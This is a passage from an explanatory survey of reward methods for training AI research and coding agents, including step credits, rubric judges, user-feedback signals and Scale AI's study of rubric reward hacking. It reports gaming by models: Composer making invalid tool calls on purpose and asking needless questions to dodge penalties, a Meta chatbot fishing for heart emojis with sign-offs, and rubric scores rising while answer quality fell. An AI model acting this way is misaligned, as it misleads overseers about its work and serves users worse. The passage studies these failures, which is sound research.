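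On seven sets of short factual questions, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2 when trained with IGPO and 51.9 with GRPO. The gap was wider for a three-billion-parameter model (48.9 against 32.3). Small models more often fail on every attempt at a question. IGPO can still reward the searches that came closest in those cases, while GRPO cannot.

The heat-pump report has no correct answer whose probability the model could calculate. A developer could use the probability of a reference report instead, but that would depend heavily on the report's wording, and a search that supports a different, equally good outline would seem useless. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited in open-ended settings because it needs known answers.

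Another option is to train a reward model to score steps. To learn what a step is worth, developers often have the agent finish the attempt several times from that point. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that this is too expensive for search agents, because the agent has to run new searches each time.

### How Dr.Credit rewards a turn

*Dr.Credit*, published in September 2026 by a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, uses the task's rubric to judge each turn. A search can't satisfy a criterion such as "explains why the totals differ", but it can find evidence that the report will need. For each criterion, the method therefore keeps a list of the evidence found so far in the attempt. The agent has one tool for searching and another for opening up to two pages. When it opens pages, scoring works as follows:

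1. A judge reads the pages, one criterion and that criterion's list. It rates what the pages add as nothing new (0), a partial clue (0.2) or direct evidence for a central part of the criterion (0.5).
2. The judge repeats this for the other criteria. A program adds up the ratings and caps the total at 1.
3. The new evidence goes on the lists, so a later page that repeats it should earn nothing.

The credit for turn t is c_t = min(1, g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K), where g_k is the rating for criterion k. The sum doesn't apply the rubric's weights, although the judge receives them. A search gets the credits of any pages it found that the agent later opens, plus 0.1 for each criterion that a snippet from an unopened result supports. This total is also capped at 1.

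The program then converts the credits to advantages with GRPO's formula, (c_t − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation over all research turns in the group's eight attempts. Every token the agent wrote in a research turn gets the sum of that turn's advantage, A_turn, and A_report, the ordinary GRPO advantage of the finished report. Tokens in the report itself get only A_report. The rest of the update is the same as in GRPO.

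This invented attempt uses three criteria: why the totals differ, how orders fell when a subsidy ended, and whether there are enough installers. Suppose the group's mean credit is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the report is below average, with an advantage of −0.5.

| Turn | What earns credit | Credit | A_turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for sales figures | The two pages opened later (0.7 + 0.2) and a useful snippet from a third (0.1) | 1.0 | +2.00 | +1.50 |
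| 2. Opens a trade association's page | Explains the totals (0.5) and hints that orders fell (0.2) | 0.7 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 3. Opens a news article | Repeats the explanation (0) and mentions long waits for installers (0.2) | 0.2 | −0.67 | −1.17 |
| Writes the report | | | | −0.50 |

GRPO would have discouraged all three research turns because the report was poor, whereas Dr.Credit encourages the first two and discourages the third more strongly than GRPO would. Without the lists, the news article would have received another 0.5 for repeating the explanation, bringing its total to +0.50, the same as the page that first supplied the explanation.

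The third turn found new evidence, but less than an average turn does. Late turns are at a disadvantage because earlier ones have already collected the easy-to-find evidence. This probably pushes the agent towards shorter research.

### What the step rewards added

The team trained Qwen3-8B on DeepRubric's questions and rubrics. SFT used 1,505 trajectories from GLM-5.2, a larger model, and kept only those whose reports scored at least 0.65 on their rubrics. RL then ran for 200 steps on other questions, with 32 questions per step and eight attempts at each, or 51,200 attempts in total. The report's reward was weighted 70% on the rubric, 15% on citations, and 5% each on format, the number of tool calls and length. The GRPO baseline had the same starting model, questions, report reward and number of steps, so the two runs differed only in the credit for single turns.

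| | DeepRubric's questions | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 59.3 | 69.2 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 52.4 |
| GRPO | 67.4 | 75.4 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Dr.Credit | 70.6 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5 | 76.7 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 63.6 |

The step rewards added 3.5 points on average, and the gain was the same on ResearchRubrics' human-written criteria. With the same tools, five much larger models averaged between 59.8 and 63.6, with Kimi K3 the highest. They worked within Dr.Credit's limits of 20 turns and about 32,000 tokens of context, so their results may understate what they can do. Even so, Kimi K3 was well ahead on ResearchRubrics.

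In ablations, the team removed one part of the method at a time. Without the evidence lists, the average on three benchmarks fell by 3.0 points, almost as much as without any step rewards (3.5). Rewarding relevant pages therefore added only about half a point, and the rest of the gain came from rewarding new evidence. It seems each version was trained only once, so half a point could easily be chance.

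Crediting searches helped too. The four-benchmark average was 59.7 when only opened pages earned credit, 60.4 when the searches that found them also did, and 61.7 with credit for snippets. Passing part of each turn's advantage back to all earlier turns lowered the average to 59.9. Many earlier turns have nothing to do with a later discovery, so crediting them all may bring back some of the original problem.

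### Collecting evidence for its own sake

An agent that earns rewards for evidence might keep searching when it already has enough, or collect facts that never reach the report. *OpenReward* (2025) tested a similar risk while training a model that uses tools to judge long answers. The model searched too much when tool use earned a reward even when its final judgement was wrong, and too little when only the judgement earned one. The developers' solution was to reward tool use only when the judgement was correct. *LexiHorizon* (2026) applies the same idea to search agents by multiplying the bonus for searching by the answer's score, so an answer that scores zero earns no bonus.

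Dr.Credit has no such condition. In the example, the agent earns credit for opening the trade association's page even though it writes a poor report. This is deliberate, because an agent can research well and then write badly, but the agent would earn the same credit if it left the evidence out of the report.

Two other features limit the risk. The lists stop the agent from earning credit twice for the same fact. *EG-GRPO* (2026) similarly credits search agents for each fact on a fixed list only when it first appears. Dr.Credit also compares each turn with the average turn instead of adding up credits over the attempt, so an extra visit that finds little gets a negative advantage and the agent can't gain by padding its research.

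The results suggest that this works. During training, the average number of turns fell from 13.2 to 7.8. On validation questions, the Dr.Credit agent used its page-opening tool 365 times, compared with 668 for the GRPO agent. With research limited to eight turns, the Dr.Credit agent's reports scored 67.7, more than the GRPO agent's best score of 66.4, which took twelve turns.

The opposite risk, stopping too early, may be more serious. With more than ten turns, the GRPO agent had found slightly more evidence in total, by the judge's count. The extra evidence didn't lead to better reports on these questions, but it might on a task that depends on one obscure document. These tests also count the evidence the agent found without checking how much of it the report used.

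### RubricEM: rewarding stages and reflections

*RubricEM*, a May 2026 paper from Google and the University of Illinois, rewards larger parts of an attempt. Its agent works in four marked stages. It plans the research and writes its own checklist, then searches, reviews the evidence against the checklist, and writes the report. Qwen3-8B learned this format by SFT on 10,744 trajectories from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

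In RL, another Gemini model compares eight attempts at a question and writes criteria for each stage, much as DR Tulu's rubric writer does for whole reports. It then gives each stage a score R between 0 and 1. A good plan matters mainly for the work it makes possible, so each stage also receives part of the later stages' scores:

| Stage | R | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.64 |
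| Research | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.58 |
| Review | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.98 |
| Report | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The scores here are invented, but the multipliers (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) are from the paper. GRPO then compares each stage's return with the returns for the same stage in the other seven attempts. The method can therefore give a good plan and a bad report in the same attempt different advantages, but all searches in that attempt share one advantage, whether or not they were useful.

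RubricEM also trains the model to learn from past attempts. After each group of attempts, a program picks one at random, and the model writes eight reflections on it, each with criteria and lessons for next time. A judge, which has seen the attempt's scores, rates each reflection on whether it identifies the attempt's real strengths and weaknesses (40%), whether its advice is specific (30%), and whether it is balanced and useful for other questions (30%). These ratings are the rewards for training the model to write better reflections. The best reflection goes into a store, and the agent sees it when retrying the same question three steps later or attempting a similar one.

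RL raised RubricEM's average on four benchmarks from 49.2 to 55.5 in 1,400 steps, while DR Tulu averaged 53.6 after 1,900. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, about 10,400 and 9,700 GPU hours. But much of RubricEM's lead may come from its search tool, which uses a Gemini model to summarize results. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 58.4 on ResearchQA with this tool and 46.3 with DR Tulu's tools.

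A better test compares four versions that started from the same SFT model, used the same search tool and trained for 600 steps. Stage rewards and reflections each improved on DR Tulu's method of scoring only the report, and the combination did best. None of these agents saw stored reflections during the test, so reflection training seems to have improved the agent itself. Giving agents the stored reflections at test time helped the RubricEM agent further but did not help the agent trained without them.

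RubricEM's stage scores may be easier to exploit than Dr.Credit's scores. Dr.Credit's judge relies mainly on text from web pages, whereas RubricEM's judge also scores plans and reviews that the agent wrote, and an agent can learn to write an impressive plan. RubricEM tested whether its judge was inferring the quality of the early stages from the final report. When the judge scored 2,045 criteria again with the report hidden, 89.9% of the scores stayed the same. This shows that the scores are fairly stable, but not that they are accurate.

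### The price of judging every step

Dr.Credit needs about 29 extra judgements per attempt, or 1.5 million over the whole run. Scoring a report on its rubric takes about seven, plus the citation checks. The average time to score an attempt rose from 2.4 to 23 seconds. Training still took 64 hours instead of 75, because the attempts became shorter and the judge could score finished attempts while others were still running. However, the 64 hours don't include the computing time of the separate machines that ran the judge. In the cost formula, V rises and R falls, and the net effect depends on the relative prices of judging and searching.

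*RubricEM* needs far fewer calls than Dr.Credit. Both methods make 256 attempts per training step, but Dr.Credit needs about 7,400 extra judgements for them, while RubricEM needs 288 calls, plus those for reflections. Each RubricEM call is longer because it covers a whole attempt, but this avoids sending the same text to the judge many times. *RubricEM* estimates that its judging cost 60–70% less than that of DR Tulu, which scores each criterion separately.

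### Can step rewards replace the final result?

In February 2026, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, tested step rewards on tasks with checkable results. One of their tests was OSWorld, where a human-written script checks whether the agent completed each computer task. After each step, a reward model gives three verdicts, each +1 for progress or −1 for a mistake or no progress. The step's reward is

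R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3

where O is +1 if the attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails, and S₁ to S₃ are the verdicts. A step that all three verdicts approve gets 0 in a failed attempt and 2 in a successful one. Training then compares the step with the same-numbered step in other attempts, which avoids Dr.Credit's bias against late turns.

The reward model learns at the same time. Its reward for each verdict is R × S, which favors verdicts that agree with the combined signal. A third part of the system makes tasks easier or harder to suit the agent.

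| What changes during training | OSWorld | AlfWorld (text game) | LiveBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 40.4% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Agent and reward model | 49.6% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| Agent, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 60.2% | 43.2% |

For coding, the agent writes a program in one go and the reward model writes tests for it, so the coding column is weak evidence about long tasks.

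Wang and colleagues also trained a computer-control agent on the reward model's verdicts alone, and it did better than an agent trained only on the scripts' results. The verdicts correctly predicted the outcome of an OSWorld attempt only about 60% of the time, so the advantage probably came from the reward model giving feedback at every step.

This doesn't show that developers can do without human-made checks, because the reward model was trained on the scripts' results. Open-ended work has no such scripts. A developer could train a reward model on rubric scores instead, but the model would also learn the rubric judge's mistakes.

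*Dr.Credit* makes a similar comparison for research reports in its ablations. When research turns received only the step credit, the average was 1.2 points higher than when they received only the report's advantage, and using both added another 2.3 points. Step rewards can therefore beat a final score on open-ended work too, but here the final score was also a model's judgement. The same judge used the same rubric for both signals, so neither could correct for something important that the rubric left out.

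## Early Experience: learning from the agent's own actions without a grader

An agent can also learn without a judge by observing the consequences of its actions. For example, a search may return only advertisements, a booking form may reject a date, or a click may open the wrong menu. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) turned such consequences into training data. Their method does not score the agent's actions, but it needs expert demonstrations to start from.

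### Trying what the expert did not do

The method splits expert trajectories into single steps. Each step pairs a state, such as the web page the agent sees, with the action the expert took there. At every state, the agent also tries several other actions, and a program records what happens. Zhang and colleagues use these records in two ways.

In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict what an action will lead to. For a state s, an action a and the next state s′, training minimizes

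−log p(s′ | s, a)

The training is ordinary SFT, except that the model learns to reproduce text from the environment instead of text from an expert. For instance, an agent that tries to book a flight for an invalid date learns to predict the error message. After one pass through this data, the model trains on the expert's actions as usual. ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, had 21,031 expert steps. Adding eight alternative actions for each step gave 189,279 examples.

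In *self-reflection*, the model receives the expert's action, a few alternatives and the outcomes of all of them, and writes an explanation, c, of why the expert's action was better. Training then minimizes −log p(c, a | s), so the model learns to produce the reasoning and then the expert's action. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the agent's alternative is a red one for $30. The model explains that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson that also applies to other products. RubricEM also trains its model to write reflections, but a judge scores them.

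The model seems to need to see the outcomes of alternative actions for its explanations to be useful. When it explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, was only 25.0%, compared with 47.3% for plain imitation.

### Eight environments, each with a checker

The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, in all eight environments. SearchQA's score measures word overlap with the known answer.

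| Environment | What a program checks | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | Goal reached | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | Goal reached | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (trips of several days) | Budget and other constraints | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software functions) | Correct calls and results | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
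| Tau-Bench (customer service) | Correct changes to orders | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (factual questions) | Known answer | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Product matches the request | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | Task completed | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat imitation on every benchmark, although some gains were measured on few tasks. On the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, the agent's successes rose from about eight to 14. The result on TravelPlanner is stronger. Self-reflection raised the number of acceptable plans from 31 to 58 out of 180, with only 45 plans as expert data.

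Each of the eight environments has a program that can grade the result, so none is fully open-ended. Zhang and colleagues withheld the grades during this stage of training. TravelPlanner comes closest to being open-ended because many different plans can pass. But its program checks constraints such as budget, room type and cuisine, so a dull trip that meets them all counts as a success. WebArena and SearchQA allow an enormous number of actions, but a program can still check their final results.

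Zhang and colleagues also used the checkers to help select the expert trajectories. For Tau-Bench, a strong model attempted each task four times, and they kept one attempt that earned full reward. For SearchQA they kept attempts with the right answer, and for WebArena only successful ones. So although the agent's own actions needed no grader, selecting several sets of demonstrations did. A developer working on market reports would have to find good demonstrations some other way.

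### Fewer demonstrations and a better start for RL

On WebShop, either method trained on an eighth of the demonstrations (about 200 of 1,571 shopping sessions) beat imitation trained on all of them. On ALFWorld, half of the demonstrations were enough.

Zhang and colleagues then restored the rewards in three environments and ran GRPO from each starting point, with the same settings and number of steps. These are the results for the same Llama model.

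| Training before RL | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 0.8 | 38.4 |
| Imitation | 93.8 | 80.5 | 47.1 |
| World modelling | 97.7 | 91.4 | 49.8 |
| Self-reflection | 98.5 | 89.8 | 51.0 |

The SearchQA column averages four sets of questions, so it is not comparable with the earlier table. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early experience raises the maximum performance that RL can reach. However, their runs all stopped after the same number of steps, so the imitation-trained agent might have caught up in a longer run.

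It is also unclear how much the agent gains from knowing its environment better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, in which RL rewards a model for predicting the next state accurately. They replaced the correct next state with one from an unrelated step in one version, and rewarded predictions by coin toss in another.

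| Reward on ALFWorld | Accurate predictions | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| Match with the real next state | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Match with an unrelated state | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin toss | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Training on unrelated states made the predictions much worse but kept about 90% of the improvement. Much of that improvement probably came from practice in producing usable actions, since actions failed in 63% of the untrained model's steps but in less than 20% after any of these kinds of training. Early Experience may differ, because it was compared with an agent that had already learned usable actions by imitation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test training on unrelated states. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk about work at the AI company Prime Intellect, Brown (2026) also reports that training on tool responses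 helped in some environments but not others.

Expert trajectories remain necessary. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) trained a small model to predict next states, then applied RL without imitation in between. The model reached only 13.2% on ALFWorld, far below its score when trained with RL alone.

Open-ended work poses a further problem for self-reflection, because the model is always told to justify the expert's choice, even if an alternative was just as good. In one published example, a shopper wants blue wireless headphones for under $130, and the product comes in blue with or without ears. The expert chooses the pair without ears, and the model rejects the other because it "may not be the desired style", although the shopper never mentioned ears. A researcher writing about heat pumps makes dozens of choices like this, and a model trained to justify each one may learn one analyst's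 habits as if they were rules.

The agent must also be able to return to the same state and try a different action. This is easy in a simulated shop but harder on a real travel site, where trying an alternative might mean buying a ticket.

### Composer: programmers' reactions as a reward

Users show something about the quality of a product's work when they keep or undo an edit, ask for a correction, or rephrase a request. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used such reactions to train Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% increase is relative, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

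Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version. Each cycle covers billions of tokens.
2. A program converts these responses into rewards, and RL updates the model.
3. The team runs the new version on its coding tests to catch any serious decline.
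4. If the results are good, the new version goes to users.

A/B tests, which give different users different versions, showed modest gains for Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the starting values or the formula for the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much better the code became.

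The Composer team reports that it originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Without intervention, it would have made fewer and fewer edits.

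Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because users who want to get something done will notice. But they report that they caught Composer's needless questions by monitoring how often it edited code, and the reward alone would have kept reinforcing those questions.

### Hearts, goodbyes and the number of users needed

Meta has published more about the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot to predict whether people would attach a heart emoji to each one, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more.

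People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, and both versions did worse than the original on helpfulness and safety.

About 0.1% of replies receive a heart. Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in their training data, which contained 100,000 hearts. If each heart went to a different reply, collecting them took about 100 million replies. A start-up with a few hundred customers could not collect that many. Corrections from its customers would contain more information than hearts, but there would still be too few to average out the customers' moods and tastes.

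### When the fault appears weeks later

Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. If an edit contains a fault that corrupts customer records and nobody notices for four weeks, Cursor could release about 134 further versions in that time, at one every five hours. The users' early reaction would also be wrong, because an edit that stays in the code looks like a success until someone finds the fault.

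The client who receives the heat-pump report can likewise judge its layout, its tone and whether its conclusions sound plausible on the first day. But the client may discover only after ordering too much stock that the sales total counted shipments, not installations. By then the trajectory has already received a good reward, and the client may complain to the supplier instead of the developer.

Waiting for the final outcome also means training on data from a much older model, which Jackson and colleagues say is harder and more likely to exaggerate a habit. Late outcomes also have many causes. Han and colleagues found that signals as distant as whether a user returns can be much harder to predict from a reply. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with only 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. Hearts are therefore a weak guide to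 whether people keep using the chatbot, and an even weaker guide to whether its advice was right.

Tests with live users catch some failures but may end too soon to catch others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat characters at Meta, describes a version that the reward model scored higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. But in the A/B test, a measure of how much people used it fell by 2.9%. Each test ran for one week, so it could not reveal harm that takes a month to appear.

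Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before giving the user a finished result to judge. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It should help with faults the user can see in the result, but not with those that appear only when it is used.

### Learning from a written correction

A heart or an accepted edit gives the model one bit of information, while a message such as "your total counts shipments" identifies the mistake. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on messages like this without turning them into a score.

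Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), uses the model as its own teacher. The model first answers a request, x, and the user replies with a message, o. A program then adds this message to the original request and calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its old answer if it had known what the user would say. The advantage of token i is

A_i = log p(token i | x, o) − log p(token i | x)

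where both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.06. The advantages are +0.10 and −2.30, so training leaves the "YES" almost alone and strongly discourages carrying on. If the user had changed the subject, the probabilities would hardly have moved, and neither would the model.

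Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations with older chatbots, chosen because they contained complaints, corrections or similar feedback.

| Test | Before | After | After training on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
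| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the data was a by-product of ordinary use. A four-billion-parameter model initially scored 37.9 on AlpacaEval. Training it to imitate the old chatbots' answers lowered its score to 18.9, whereas SDPO raised it to 46.1. These tests consist of single answers, so they don't show how well the method handles a 50-step research task, where it would have to link a complaint to the specific search that prompted it.

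Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, also used SDPO with error messages and failed tests from programming problems. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of the problems after SDPO, compared with 41.2% after GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts. The advantage was larger for bigger models, which are better at working out what a message implies. But error reports don't always help, even with a large model. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model that wrote code for graphics chips succeeded on 26.3% of tasks when its training included error reports and on 30.4% when it didn't.

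### Who writes the criticism

A compiler can report an error in a program, but a useful comment on a research report requires someone who understands the subject. The agent itself is a poor source of such comments. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked research agents to revise their reports. Without outside help, the agents broke about as much as they fixed. One round of comments on gaps in their research raised their scores by 8 to 15 points. Further rounds added little, because the agents rewrote the whole report each time and no longer met up to 24% of the criteria they had already satisfied.

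Those comments were based on the rubric criteria each report had failed, so the agents still benefited from a grader, though it gave written feedback instead of scores. Other methods use both. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, train a model to produce its improved second draft at the first attempt, on tasks including creative writing, but how strongly each draft is reinforced still depends on a reward. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines RL with written hints, and people have to write a fixed hint for each kind of reward.

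A critic doesn't have to be a very large model. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter critic trained for creative writing and research tasks outperformed a 120-billion-parameter critic without that training. The smaller critic's training took into account whether the writing model acted on the advice and improved the part it addressed, since even a correct comment may not help a model that doesn't know how to use it.

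For the heat-pump report, a few dozen recorded research sessions might be enough to teach an agent how to search, if it could practise on stored web pages, but they would not teach it which sales figure a particular client needs. A knowledgeable client could explain that in a sentence, and SDPO could train the agent on it without waiting for thousands of others to react. But SDPO would train the agent just as readily on a correction that was wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish honest corrections from attempts to manipulate the model, so a developer who trains on customers' messages still has to decide which customers to trust.

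## Scale AI's study of reward hacking: when rubric scores rise and quality does not

A model's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse, as happened with the medical model described earlier. The cause may be a lax judge, an incomplete rubric, or both. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) measured the two causes separately.

### One judge for training and three for checking

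Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions. The training judge and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers using the same rubrics. If the training judge's scores rise and the stronger judges' scores do not, the extra points must come from differences in judging. To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues also had the stronger models compare, without a rubric, answers from before and after training.

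Before training, they measured how often several possible judges disagreed with the majority of the three. The table gives these disagreements as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong credit, medicine | Wrong rejection, medicine | Wrong credit, science | Wrong rejection, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
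| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Wrongly crediting an answer is the more dangerous error, because training then reinforces that answer. A judge's size does not reliably predict its accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did almost as well as a model six times as large, while Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited about a third of all criteria.

The three stronger judges can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They scored agreement by macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The three stronger judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. GPT-OSS-120B therefore matched the experts as well as the models that checked it did, so some of its disagreements with those models may not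 be errors.

### The exploitation rate

To see what training was teaching the model, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three stronger judges reject. This invented example applies the rate to the heat-pump report.

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at the last check | Credited now | Stronger judges who agree |
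|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives annual sales with year and source | 3 | No | Yes | 3 |
| Explains why the totals differ | 2 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Explains how subsidies affect demand | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Compares at least three manufacturers | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Mentions the shortage of installers | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The new credits have a total weight of 8. All three stronger judges reject two of them, with a combined weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The criterion about installers doesn't count because the training judge had already credited it. The measure is cautious because all three stronger judges must reject a credit for it to count as exploited, which excludes the criterion about subsidies because one of them accepts it.

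| | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The sign of hacking is the increase in the rate, which appeared only with the weak judge. The rate can start high without hacking. The original model met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by the stronger judges' count, so a modest number of wrong credits made up a large part of the total. The rate also rose with larger models. When the team repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

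Training with the weak judge still helped at first. In medicine, the score from the stronger judges rose from 25% to 38%, then fell to 36% while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria and a different judge, also rose and then fell, from 21.4% to 29.3% after 200 steps and then to 27.7% by step 450. The paper reports that this lost a quarter of the gain, but the loss calculated from its published scores is 19%. When the model was trained with the strong judge, its HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

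### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and had language models sort them by cause. The heat-pump examples are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for sales and their source, and the report gives only sales |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The report recommends waiting for a new subsidy without explaining why, and the judge supplies the reason itself |
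| Checks too loosely | 29.4% | The report discusses installers in general, and the judge credits a specific claim about waiting times |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The most common error was accepting one half of a two-part criterion, despite instructions to give credit only if every part was met. Splitting such criteria into separate ones might therefore help more than better instructions, though it would require more verdicts.

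### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Three strong judges are too expensive for many developers to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses the model's own probabilities. The model writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its instructions. A program then calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

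gap = average log p(token | question) − average log p(token | question, rubric)

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. As the model learns what the rubrics reward, it becomes more likely to write such answers unprompted, and the gap moves towards zero. The developer can stop training when the gap no longer shrinks. SDPO uses a similar comparison, with a user's complaint in place of the rubric.

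In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' score was highest. The weak judge's score did not indicate this peak, since it was highest at or near the end of training.

The test also showed that RL had taught the model little compared with what it could already do. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model met 75% of the medical criteria, about twice the best score it reached through training when the rubric wasn't in the prompt. Users don't supply rubrics, so this can't replace training, but it suggests that the model's main difficulty was working out what a good answer should include.

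### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Training with the strong judge solved most of the first problem but exposed a second. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger judges compare the resulting medical model's answers to 500 questions with the original model's, and also rate the answers from 1 to 7. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

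| | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

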